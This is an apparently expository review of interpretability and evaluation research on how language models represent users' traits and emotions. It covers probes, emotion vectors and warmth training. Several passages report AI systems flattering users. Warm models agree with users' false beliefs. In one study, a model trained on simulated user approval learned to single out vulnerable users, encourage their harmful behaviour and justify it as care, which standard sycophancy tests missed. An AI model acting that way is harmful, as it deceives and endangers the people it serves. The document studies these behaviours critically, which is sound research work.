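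The models differ in ways that this average does not show. The table gives the preprint's percentages of correct answers with and without a sad statement from the user.

| Model | Original, no statement | Original, sad user | Warm, no statement | Warm, sad user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 70.7 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 58.1 |
| Llama-70B | 78.5 | 78.6 | 73.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 81.6 | 73.0 | 60.8 |
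| Mistral-Small | 83.0 | 81.7 | 67.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 90.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 |

The warm versions of Llama and Qwen were 7 to 12 points less accurate when the user was sad. Warm GPT-4o and Mistral-Small were no less accurate for sad users than for others, although warmth training had made them less accurate for everyone. Warmth training can therefore make a model's accuracy depend on the user's mood, but it doesn't always.

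The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' mistakes. When users added a false belief to the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. For example, a warm model might comfort a sad user who thinks the Earth is flat and then agree that it is. When the user was both sad and mistaken, warm Qwen-32B answered 49.3% of questions correctly, compared with 76.8% for the original. The sympathy also makes a wrong answer easier to accept, which is a problem for someone asking about a drug's side effects.

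To check whether something other than warmth was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so further training alone was not the cause. Warm replies were shorter, but length explained little of the gap. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth in human conversation often goes together with avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns one may pick up the other. That explanation requires only associations between styles of text, but it is also compatible with a model that estimates the user is fragile and therefore doesn't correct them.

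### Training for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded a model for pleasing particular users, which the warmth experiment did not do. Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to simulated users, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

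In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they felt tempted by something harmful, such as drug use. Some users gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior, while others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues show two users who received opposite replies, though their opening messages were almost identical except for their character traits. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

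This experiment is useful because we know what the training rewarded. The model adapted to each user to win approval, which matches the approval hypothesis. An evaluator who checked only how well replies fitted the user would have rated the model highly. Standard sycophancy tests also missed the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's well-being. A model can therefore write about what is good for the user even when its behavior depends on the user's approval.

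Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, and the researchers built the harmful preferences into the simulation. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often commercial training produces it.

### What ratings of empathy measure

Many evaluations measure how empathetic or warm a reply seems, and AI does well on them. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht titled *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. A high rating therefore shows that a reply conveys concern, which may comfort the reader, but not that the concern depended on anything about that reader.

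Their automatic measure of warmth uses GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how likely a reply would be after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". It does not take the user's message as input, so "I'm so sorry, that must be hard" gets the same score whether the user has lost a job or won a prize.

Human raters who see both the message and the reply would notice that mismatch. But if every message in the test comes from someone in distress, a model that consoles everybody will do as well as one that responds to each person. To separate them, an evaluator needs a comparison:

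responsiveness = average warmth toward distressed users − average warmth toward calm users

If raters give a model 6 out of 7 for its replies to both distressed and calm users, its ratings are high but its responsiveness is zero. The "loving" pattern that rose before every answer suggests that models may be uniformly warm in this way, and warmth training encourages it. Ibrahim and colleagues drew their training conversations equally from requests for facts, advice, code and other things, and used GPT-4o to make every reply warmer, whether or not the user seemed to need it.

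A positive difference would still not show that the replies fit the individual. To test this, a researcher could take the replies to two distressed users, one bereaved and one laid off, remove any mention of the event, and swap them. If raters liked the swapped replies just as much, the model would be responding to distress in general and not to either person.

### Effects without a route

All of the comparisons between users measure what statisticians call a total effect:

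total effect = average reply score with the cue − average reply score without it

Shin and colleagues measured a total effect of 12.9 points, which could come through the model's representation of the user, through direct associations between words, or through both.

A total effect near zero is just as ambiguous. The user's distress may not have affected Claude Opus 4.8's reply, or it may have made the tone gentler, which raised the score, and the warnings firmer, which lowered it by about as much. Shin and colleagues report that the model treated signs of vulnerability as a reason for more caution, which fits the second possibility better.

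Researchers can try to reveal a model's estimate of the user's distress by asking for it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model read the whole conversation, then rate the user's distress and its confidence in that rating before it replies. But the model then reads its own rating, such as "moderate", as it writes the reply. Any change in the reply could come from that written rating, even if the model makes no such estimate unless asked.

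## Reading who the user is from a model's activations

A probe can look for a model's estimate of the user without the model having to write one down. Chen and colleagues built probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B for a dashboard that shows people what the chatbot has assumed about them. Real chats seldom come with reliable facts about the user, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play users of a given kind. This gave them between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each of four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each attribute had two to four categories; for age, these were child, adolescent, adult and older adult.

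They recorded activations in two places. For their "reading" probes, they appended an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the residual stream at its last word. For their "control" probes, they added nothing and took the residual stream at the last token of the user's message, just before the reply. On conversations not used in training, accuracy was 0.94 to 0.98 for the reading probes and 0.91 to 0.96 for the control probes.

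The appended sentence makes the first set of figures harder to interpret. To continue "I think the age of this user is" naturally, a model has to guess an age, even if it would never have guessed one while answering a question about homework. The control probes are more informative about caring responses because they use the activations from which the reply begins.

### What the words give away by themselves

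*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that a classifier can do well on these conversations without any language model. Garg converted each conversation released by Chen and colleagues into counts of words, adjacent word pairs and strings of two to four characters. A simple classifier trained on 80% of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98 on the rest. Every reading probe scored within this text baseline's 95% confidence interval, and every control probe scored below the baseline's estimate.

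To express how much a probe adds, Garg divides its lead over the baseline by the largest lead it could have had:

U_H = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is the accuracy that a perfect reader of the full text would reach. It is unknown for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1. U_H is 0 when the probe does no better than the word-count baseline and 1 when the probe makes no errors. For gender, the reading probe scored 0.94 and the baseline 0.92, so U_H is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or 0.25. Garg reports 0.27 from unrounded figures.

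| Attribute | Always guessing the largest category | Text baseline | Reading probe | U_H, reading | Control probe | U_H, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.96 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 | 0.93 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.95 | −0.43 |

A negative value means the probe did worse than counting words. Garg warns against reading much into the size of these scores, because the baseline leaves little room for improvement. For education, the baseline was only about three points below a perfect score, so a control probe four points behind the baseline gets −1.17. The scores also depend on the assumed ceiling. If even a perfect reader could tell the gender of these simulated users only 95% of the time, the same two-point lead would give a U_H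 of 0.67. Garg also took the probe accuracies from the original paper without retraining the probes, so a difference of a point or two may come from different test conversations.

The clues were in what the simulated users typed, since the baseline still scored 0.91 to 0.98 when Garg removed the chatbot's replies. A baseline trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's scored 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender, and Garg concludes that part of the signal is the generating model's style. The age and status scores fit that conclusion, because a baseline trained on LLaMa2Chat's own conversations did better, at 0.93 and 0.97. The gender score fits less well, because that second baseline reached only 0.77. LLaMa2Chat's simulated men and women were probably harder to tell apart by their words.

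Garg points out that none of this shows that the model lacks a user representation. The role-players wrote the conversations to reflect each attribute, so the published accuracies cannot show whether the model has one. Garg says researchers would need data in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

A language model receives only text, so its activations cannot contain more information about the user than the text does. But researchers can choose clues that counting words would miss. "I'm older than my teacher" suggests the user is an adult, while "My teacher is older than I am" suggests little about the user's age, although the words are nearly the same. Researchers can also train the probe and the text baseline on one kind of clue and test them on another. Probes can pass such a test. Garg audited an earlier study in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes to detect whether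 a statement is true. After training on comparisons between numbers, the probes scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations, while the text baseline scored 0.49, about chance.

A low score can also mean that the researchers chose the wrong categories. Garg also discusses a small model trained on move lists from the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. A linear probe that sorted squares into black, white and empty scored 0.74, below a baseline of 0.80 that knew who had placed each disc but ignored the flips. When the categories were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe scored 0.99 against a baseline of 0.81. The model tracked the board from the point of view of the player about to move. Similarly, a chatbot might make little use of the difference between a high school and a college education but still represent whether someone needs plain language,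 which probes trained on census categories could miss.

### Deeper layers and real people

Chen and colleagues found that their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, but this doesn't answer Garg's objection that the probes may merely pick up words. Each reading probe uses the activation at a single token, the "is" at the end of the appended sentence. Before the first layer, that token's vector is the same for a child and a pensioner, and attention takes several layers to bring in information from the rest of the conversation. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even in a network that only tallied words. To answer the objection, the probe at the best layer has to be more accurate than the text baseline, which has the whole conversation from the start.

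*What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 workshop poster by Chen, Wu and colleagues, also replies to the audit, using data from real people. It reports that probes trained on simulated conversations predicted the self-reported gender of Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy, with no further training. This answers part of the audit, since a probe that had only learned how GPT-3.5 portrays women should do badly on real women. The researchers dropped non-binary users because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

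The Reddit result leaves the rest of the audit unresolved, because the poster gives no text baseline and word counts also predict gender well on Reddit. In *PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020), a classifier that used only word counts reached 89.3% on 3,084 Reddit users. That figure isn't comparable to the poster's, because the classifier was trained on Reddit data, from a collection of about 25,000 users and more than 30 million comments, while the probes had to generalize from simulated chats. The poster also doesn't identify the dataset or model behind its figure.

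A fair comparison would train a word counter on the same simulated chats and test it on the same Reddit comments. It would probably score well below 89.3%. Garg's baseline lost five to seven points on age and status when another model played the users, and real people must differ from GPT-3.5 more than LLaMa2Chat does. If the word counter scored far below the probes, that would be good evidence that the model combines many clues into a common signal for gender. The researchers would also have to check that the comments don't state the commenter's gender outright. Gjurković and colleagues took some of their labels from comments such as "I'm female", which a probe could classify easily.

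People who ask a chatbot for help usually write much less than a regular Reddit user. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B using real chats by people who had reported their own demographics. One of their two collections was the 8,011 conversations that Kearney and colleagues used. They scored the probes by macro F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives each group equal weight, so a probe cannot do well by always naming the largest group. The best probes scored around 40 when choosing among all the groups, and around 70 when choosing between two groups of equal size, where guessing would give about 50. Both scores are better than guessing but far below what results from simulated users suggested. The researchers also asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to state the demographics of the people in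 the 8,011 conversations. It did better than always naming the largest group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

These chats may reveal less about the user than ordinary ones. In one collection, researchers told most participants to discuss their values or something controversial, and in the other, most participants started from a ready-made prompt. Someone asking about a redundancy payment reveals more about themselves than someone debating a policy. But the accuracies of 0.94 and above clearly depend on users who are acting out a type of person.

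### Stated identity and stereotype

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) say in *Reading Between the Prompts* that Chen and colleagues' simulated users revealed who they were mostly through stereotypes. A probe trained on such conversations might therefore detect only the stereotypes, not the users' identities. The three researchers wrote 14,000 conversations from templates so that they could control both. In some, the user first stated an identity, such as being 16 years old, and in others the user gave no such information. The user then asked for advice on food, drinks, hobbies or teasing by friends. The items mentioned were either neutral, such as bread, or linked to a group in earlier research, such as beer for men.

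Probes trained on the opening messages alone could detect a stated identity in all three models when the later topics were neutral, though not equally well. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were still over 90% accurate after six more exchanges, while accuracy for age on OLMo 2 7B fell to 67%. When the user stated no identity, the probes in all three models tended to place the user in the stereotyped group, especially for gender and race.

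This is stronger evidence against the wording explanation than the Reddit figure. A word counter trained on the same openings could not learn to link a hobby to a gender, because the openings contain no hobbies, so the link must come from the model. But the researchers inserted the sentence "I think the gender of this user is" before reading the activations, so the model may have made the link only when prompted to.

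The experiment also casts doubt on how useful such a representation would be for care. For some groups, stereotypes outweighed what users had said about themselves. In one conversation, a user tells Gemma 2 9B that he is male, then talks about interests such as clothing design, and the model treats him as a woman. Attention to the particular person, in Noddings's sense, would have required at least remembering what he said.

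### When somebody else takes over the keyboard

People share accounts, so a useful estimate of the user has to change when the user does. One small, informal study trained age probes on Llama-3.2 3B, using 600 of Chen and colleagues' conversations, and tracked their estimates at layer 20 of 28. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote test conversations with five user messages each, the first two from a user in one age group and the last three from a user in another. There were four conversations for each of the twelve possible changes of age group. In one, a boy asks about the biggest dinosaur, says he has to go to bed, and hands over to his mother, who asks for dinosaur activities for a six-year-old.

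After an announcement like this, the probe's prediction switched to the new age group almost immediately. Without an announcement, the switch took zero to two exchanges on average, depending on the new user's age, and was fastest for adolescents. In one unannounced change from a child to an adult, the probe still predicted "adolescent" at the adult's second message.

The study had no text baseline, and it trained its probes on conversations in which the words alone reveal the user's age. A classifier that only counted words would also switch after a message or two, as memos about project deadlines began to outweigh questions about teddy bears. The speed of the change therefore shows that the probe's reading follows recent messages, but not that the model has noticed a different person. A probe that switched sooner than the word-counting classifier would be stronger evidence of that.

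The same study also asked the model directly which age group the user belonged to. The model overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the user's age. It did no better when told to reply with a code word for each age group. The probe could recover the user's age from the activations, but the model made almost no use of that information, even when the question required it.

### Information that the model does not use

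A probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's reply. Suppose an activation consisted of only two numbers: a, which is high when the user is a child, and b, which is high when the question is about money. If the next layer computes only 3b, a probe can read "child" from a with perfect accuracy, but changing a will not affect the reply. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and later layers respond strongly to some directions and barely to others.

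During pretraining, a model can learn to estimate traits such as the user's age because they help predict the user's next words. This estimate can still be in the activations when the reply starts, even if the reply doesn't need it.

Whether the information a probe finds can affect the reply also depends on where it is in the model. The model doesn't use the last layer's output at earlier tokens to produce the reply, so information found there has no effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar case in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from the final layer's vectors for the objects, but replacing those vectors with ones from a different image no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors did change the answer, although probes recovered little of the count. So a probe's failure to find information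 doesn't prove that the activations have no influence.

A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the attribute. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Similarly, a probe for "child" could be responding to mentions of school. If the model simplifies its answers whenever school comes up, it will seem to be adapting to children, but it will also oversimplify its answers to teachers.

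Experiments on truth probes show that the information a probe can read from a model's activations can differ greatly from what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe down into simpler patterns in the activations and deleted some of them. Deleting patterns chosen partly for how active they were changed the model's behavior in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as deleting the patterns that best matched the probe. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear classifier recovered the truth from the activations with perfect accuracy, although the model never answered truthfully in trials that involved a rival. Pushing the activations along the classifier's direction, by up to 8.6% of their typical size, produced no consistent change over 1,000 trials at each strength. Stronger pushes might have an effect, and the test could have detected only an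 increase in truthfulness because the model was never truthful without them.

Even when a model does use the information, the best place to read it may not be the best place to change it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared layers in models that handle sound and images as well as text. Probes worked best where the information had finished building up, while steering generally worked best earlier, before the model had settled on a word, though in one model it worked best late. Chen and colleagues also steered the model with the less accurate of their two kinds of probe, the control probes, although the two kinds differ in the token they read, not the layer.

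Some evidence about how models use attributes of the user does not require editing the model. Neplenbroek and colleagues added some of Kearney and colleagues' questions to the end of real chats, but recorded the answers instead of the probability of "Yes". Differences between demographic groups were small. Even the most distinct groups got different answers to at most two of 50 questions, and where their recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap averaged $342. Individual conversations could move the recommended salary by as much as $20,000, and the best predictor was the topic. Recommendations were higher for people who had talked about luxury travel and lower for those who had talked about budget travel or looking for a job.

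The researchers also compared pairs of users. When two people had discussed different topics, Gemma's salary recommendations for them differed by $1,677 on average if they belonged to the same demographic group and by $1,681 if they did not. For people who had discussed the same topic, the figures were $1,483 and $1,508. Topic also helps explain why younger users got slightly lower salary recommendations on average, because younger people talk about job hunting more often and Gemma tended to recommend lower salaries after those conversations.

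Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that the models are unlikely to infer users' demographics and adjust their advice to match. That seems right for the categories they tested, such as age and gender. But the models could still be using an estimate of the user that the researchers had no label for. For example, someone planning a budget trip is often short of money, and a model might recommend a lower salary for that reason. A regression on topics cannot rule this out, because the topic would predict the salary whether its words affected the recommendation directly or through such an estimate.

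## Reading the user's feelings and the feelings prepared for the reply

Feelings are harder to read from activations than age or gender. They can change from one message to the next, and a probe that detects sadness in a conversation may be picking up the tone of the model's upcoming reply instead of the user's state. Sofroniew and colleagues designed several of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to distinguish the two.

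### Emotion vectors from short stories

The researchers started with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" and "amused" to "worn out" and "worthless". For each emotion, the model wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence, for a total of about 205,000 stories. The stories had to convey the emotion without using the word for it or any direct synonyms. In one story for "desperate", a man whose rent check has bounced again takes his games console and headphones to a pawn shop.

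The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is

v(e) = m(e) − m

where m(e) is the average over the stories about e and m is the average over all the emotions. Subtracting m removes what all the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The researchers also recorded activations on deliberately unemotional dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation there, and removed those directions from every vector.

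To read an emotion at a token, they compared the activation x with the vector v by cosine similarity:

cos(x, v) = (x · v) / (|x| |v|)

Here |x| is the length of x. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Most of the readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The stories contain no chatbot users, only characters. The "afraid" vector therefore represents fear in general, and a researcher can't tell from a high reading who is afraid. It could be the user, the Assistant, or a sister the user has mentioned.

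As a first check, the researchers wrote twelve messages that implied an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog had died that morning. In another, someone was breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone was almost dead. The matching vectors scored high just before the reply. The vectors also relate to each other much as emotions do in human psychology. They vary most along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant, which correlates at r = 0.81 with people's pleasantness ratings of 45 of the emotions.

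We can learn little about users from that second result. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find it surprising and expect that a simple analysis of the emotion words alone might show a similar pattern. *Gemotions*, a self-published replication on Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, supports their caution. It found that the pleasant–unpleasant direction was already dominant at layer 5 of 60, before the model had done much processing. The replication did not repeat the tests that distinguish the user's feelings from those prepared for the reply, so those results still come from only one model, whose activations outside researchers cannot inspect.

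### The end of the message and the start of the reply

The user's emotion and the reply's should differ for eight messages, which all ended with "What do you think?" One user was nervous about AI, one called the assistant's last answer useless, and one planned to drive through the night after more than 24 hours awake. The emotion readings at the end of the message and just before the reply correlated only weakly (r = 0.11). Some of the user's feelings, such as excitement, seemed to carry over to the second reading, but others did not. For example, that reading was calm when a user criticized the assistant.

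The researchers then had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and measured the emotions there too. The reading at the last token before the reply correlated with the reply's emotions at r = 0.87, compared with only 0.59 for the reading at the end of the user's message. So before writing the first word, the model does seem to have a representation of the reply's emotions that is not just a copy of the user's.

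However, twenty tokens are only about fifteen words. The reply to the person who had been fired stopped at "A few thoughts:", before giving any advice. We can therefore use these readings to judge the tone of an opening but not the advice. The last token before the reply also has an advantage over the other position, because it is right next to the text it predicts.

We also can't combine the three correlations to estimate how much of the user's emotion reaches the reply through the last token. If the end of the message correlates at 0.11 with the last token, and the last token correlates at 0.87 with the reply, then 0.59 is about the highest possible correlation between the end of the message and the reply. A correlation that high would require the two readings together to determine the reply's emotions almost exactly. More likely, the researchers calculated the three figures over different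 sets of readings.

### A happy user in danger

In one message that Sofroniew and colleagues tested, the user feels really great, has just taken some Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol), is free of pain and asks for help getting more. The message had two versions that differed only in the dose, which was a safe 1,000 mg in one and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other.

The two doses produced no clear difference in the emotion readings in the early layers, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. This gap appeared on the user's words and was largest at the last token before the reply. In a related test with a plainer message about taking Tylenol for back pain, Sofroniew and colleagues found that "afraid" rose and "calm" fell as the dose increased to dangerous levels.

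This result is valuable because it separates three things a response might track. The user feels great and would presumably approve of help getting more, but would benefit from urgent medical attention. The "terrified" reading followed the danger rather than the cheerfulness or the request. Emotional wording is also hard to credit for the reading, because the dose differed by a single digit and a word counter trained on the stories would have no reason to associate an 8 with terror.

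The wording explanation could still hold in a narrower form. Text that mentions swallowing 8,000 mg of paracetamol is probably mostly about poisoning, so the model could link the dose to alarm without representing this person as being in danger. Changing "took" to "bought" could test this, because buying sixteen 500 mg tablets is harmless. If the "terrified" reading stayed high, the model would be reacting to the number next to the drug's name. A low reading would show that it had worked out what the number meant for the user.

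The user isn't terrified, so the "terrified" vector can't represent the user's feelings. The researchers describe its activation on the user's words as the model's assessment of the situation. At the last token, it could equally represent the alarm of a listener who has just heard the dose, which would make it part of the reply representation. Either way, the model must have registered something about the danger first. But the researchers didn't remove the "terrified" pattern to see whether the warning in the reply would disappear, so we know only that the information is present.

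### Warmth for everybody

The "loving" vector, by contrast, was active in all twelve messages that implied an emotion, including one from a user who was drinking tea and watching the rain. It also rose before the reply in all eight scenarios. This again looks like uniform warmth.

The two findings are compatible, because a model could prepare the same warmth for everyone and still represent that one user has taken an overdose. If so, the warm phrases in a reply are weak evidence that the model has represented anything about the user, and the warnings are better evidence.

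The warmth may still not be entirely indiscriminate. It rises in every scenario, so distress isn't necessary for it, but distress might still add to it. When a user said that everything was just terrible, "loving" was active before and during the reply, and was strongest on phrases that acknowledged how hard things were. Applying the responsiveness measure to the size of the rise would show how much distress adds, if anything.

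The effects of training fit a general warmth better than one tailored to each user. The researchers compared the pretrained model with the finished model, which had also been through post-training. Averaged over their test prompts, "empathetic" had the highest reading of all 171 emotions just before the reply in both versions, at 0.035 in the pretrained model and 0.050 in the finished one. "Loving" rose only from 0.028 to 0.033. Pretraining had therefore already produced most of the warmth, which is expected if sympathy comes largely from human text. Post-training mainly made the model more reflective and gloomy and less playful and enthusiastic. It changed the readings in much the same way for neutral and emotionally difficult questions (r = 0.90 between the two sets of changes), although the changes were somewhat larger for the difficult ones.

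Two versions of a model can also show high warmth and still treat the user very differently. In one prompt, a user says they have stopped talking to most people because the assistant is the first presence that really listens, and they hope it won't tell them to spend less time with it. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both versions of the model. The earlier version expressed some concern but said it was honored by the user's trust and offered to maintain their "special connection". The finished version told the user that cutting off family and friends was a warning sign. The warmth readings alone would not have predicted this difference.

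The "loving" vector can also be active during the less helpful part of an answer. A user believed that a dead grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The vector was strongly active while the model wrote that the user was finding comfort in a meaningful pattern, and its activation fell when the model began very gently to offer an ordinary explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same in other conversations that invited sycophancy.

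These results depend on how the researchers made the vector. They also derived a second set of vectors from dialogues instead of stories. The two sets mostly agreed on the twelve messages, with an average R² of 0.66, but agreement was much lower for some emotions, including "loving" and "calm." The researchers suggest that people express these emotions differently in conversation than in fiction. If so, it is unclear which set better measures the warmth of a chatbot's reply. The finding of warmth in every scenario comes from the set derived from stories.

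### The speaker's emotion and the other person's

The second set of vectors was part of an attempt to find out how the model keeps two people's emotions apart. The researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, assigning an emotion to each at random, so that an excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then calculated four vectors for each emotion:

- the person's emotion, read while the person is speaking
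- the assistant's emotion, read while the assistant is speaking
- the assistant's emotion, read while the person is speaking
- the person's emotion, read while the assistant is speaking

The two sets of present-speaker vectors were very similar, so the model uses nearly the same pattern for the emotion of whoever is currently speaking. The two sets of other-speaker vectors were also similar to each other. But the present-speaker vectors were nearly orthogonal to the other-speaker vectors (their cosine similarity was close to 0), so the model represents "the speaker is afraid" and "the other person is afraid" along different directions. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the person and the assistant with Person 1 and Person 2, so it isn't specific to chatbots.

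While the model writes a reply, the other speaker is the user, so the other-speaker vectors are the closest thing in this work to a representation of the user's feelings at the point when it could affect the reply. These vectors make the state hypothesis more plausible because they give the model a way to represent the user's fear separately from any fear in its own reply.

They aren't clean readings of the user, though. For six emotions, the researchers looked for the present-speaker vectors that most resembled the other-speaker vector. When the other person is angry, the closest are "sorry" (0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). When the other person is afraid, the list includes "valiant" and "vigilant", but also "afraid" itself. These look like the reactions of a listener, some protective and some merely contagious. The user representation and the reply representation seem to be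 partly mixed together in one vector, and an experiment that edits it will have trouble saying which of them it has changed. (Sofroniew and colleagues did edit the model with these vectors.)

The reactions can be unkind. When the other person is nervous, the closest vectors are "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". This is consistent with the model having learned these pairings by predicting human dialogue, in which people sometimes treat a nervous person badly.

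More encouragingly, across all the emotions, the more intense the other person's emotion, the less intense the speaker's corresponding emotions tend to be (r = −0.47). There was no such pattern for how pleasant the emotions were (r = 0.07). The researchers suggest that the model may help to regulate the intensity of a conversation by answering agitation more calmly. They also caution that a model wrote the dialogues and may have done slightly better when the two randomly assigned emotions happened to suit each other, which would build the pattern into the data.

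### The search for a lasting state

To test whether the model keeps a lasting record of a person's emotion, the researchers trained a classifier on 15 emotions in several kinds of dialogue, including some in which the speaker hides the emotion, writes a story about somebody with a different one, or talks about an unrelated, neutral subject. The classifier was right 76.0% of the time for hidden emotions but only 38.6% of the time for speakers on a neutral subject, compared with 6.7% by chance.

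The neutral condition resembles a common situation in chat, such as someone who lost a job this morning asking for help with a spreadsheet. But even the 38.6% is hard to interpret, because every dialogue opened with a description of the speaker's situation and emotion, which attention can carry forward to later tokens. A classifier that read the opening would probably do well too, so these accuracies don't show that the model can infer a feeling nobody has mentioned.

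The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, because it barely responded to a large collection of ordinary documents, and the passages where it responded most had little emotional content. In their other tests, they found that emotion readings are local, meaning that they follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words.

An assistant with no lasting record of the user's distress could still take it into account, because attention lets it retrieve information from earlier text. In sixteen short texts, the researchers described two people with different emotions and then mentioned each of them again. At a later word such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, so the model retrieved the emotion when it was needed. The same could happen when a user who has mentioned losing their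 job later asks about money. The researchers think a lasting state, if there is one, may be stored in this implicit way or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

If a probe detects no distress while the user is asking about spreadsheets, the information may just not have been needed at that token. To find out, the researcher would have to ask the model something to which the distress is relevant and probe the activations there.

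During this search, the researchers also found vectors for emotions that a situation implies but the speaker doesn't express. The desperation vector activated when a character who was asked whether something was wrong brushed off the question with "No no no, it's just family stuff". A model that could do the same with users could notice distress in someone who insists they are fine. However, the tests on chat messages covered an assistant staying calm while users insulted it, not users concealing their own distress.

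### Does a good reply mirror the user?

*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) followed the user's emotion from message to reply in a much smaller open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The data came from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 conversations in which crowdworkers talked about emotional situations. The study used ten of its 32 emotions, with 400 short descriptions for each. One description labeled "sad" is close to the redundancy message, since the writer has just been laid off and needs the paycheck.

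A linear probe at layer 11 of 28 named the right emotion for 63.6% of the descriptions it had not seen in training. Guessing would give 10%, and a text baseline that used weighted word counts reached 54.6%. The lead of nine points is modest (a U_H of about 0.2, if a perfect reader would get everything right), but it is the kind of comparison that was missing from the first user-attribute probes. The lead varies a good deal between pairs of emotions:

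| Emotions to tell apart | Probe | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid or terrified | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| Angry or furious | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| Devastated or sad | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| Sad or hopeful | 97.5% | 88.1% |
| Furious or grateful | 98.0% | 87.5% |

The first two pairs suggest that the highest achievable score is well below 100%, because people hardly agree on where anger becomes fury. The model adds something to the words where the difference would matter to a listener, such as between sad and devastated.

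Next, the researchers gave the model 200 opening messages from other conversations, 20 for each emotion, and measured its attention while it replied. Only 5.8% of the attention went to the user's message. Most went to the instructions and formatting and to the marker at the start of the text. Within the message, emotion-related tokens received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the others.

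This figure is weaker evidence of concern for the user than it sounds. Bollepally and colleagues counted a token as emotion-related if its activation already pointed toward the user's emotion. Such tokens are more likely to be words like "exam" than words like "the", and a model may attend more to informative words whatever they are about. The instructions also told the model that it was a medical assistant, referred to the user's "emotional situation", and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how emotional it was. These instructions give the model a reason to look for emotional words even if it isn't trying to comfort anyone. As the researchers say, attention isn't evidence of causal influence, and they did not edit any activations to test for it.

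Finally, they compared the emotion in each message with the emotion in the reply. For each of the ten emotions they calculated a direction in the same way as Sofroniew and colleagues, by subtracting an overall average from the average for that emotion. Then they computed

drift = cos(message, d) − cos(reply, d)

where d is the direction for the user's emotion. Average similarity to d fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies, and it fell in 77% of the 200 conversations. The largest drops were for furious users (0.269) and angry users (0.229). For hopeful users there was almost no change (0.017), and replies to grateful users were more aligned with gratitude than the messages had been.

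The researchers obtained these figures by running each message and each reply through the model separately. The second number therefore measures how the finished reply reads, much as an outside classifier would, rather than what the model represented about the user while writing it. The model could have accurately represented a user's fury throughout and still scored low because its reply was calm.

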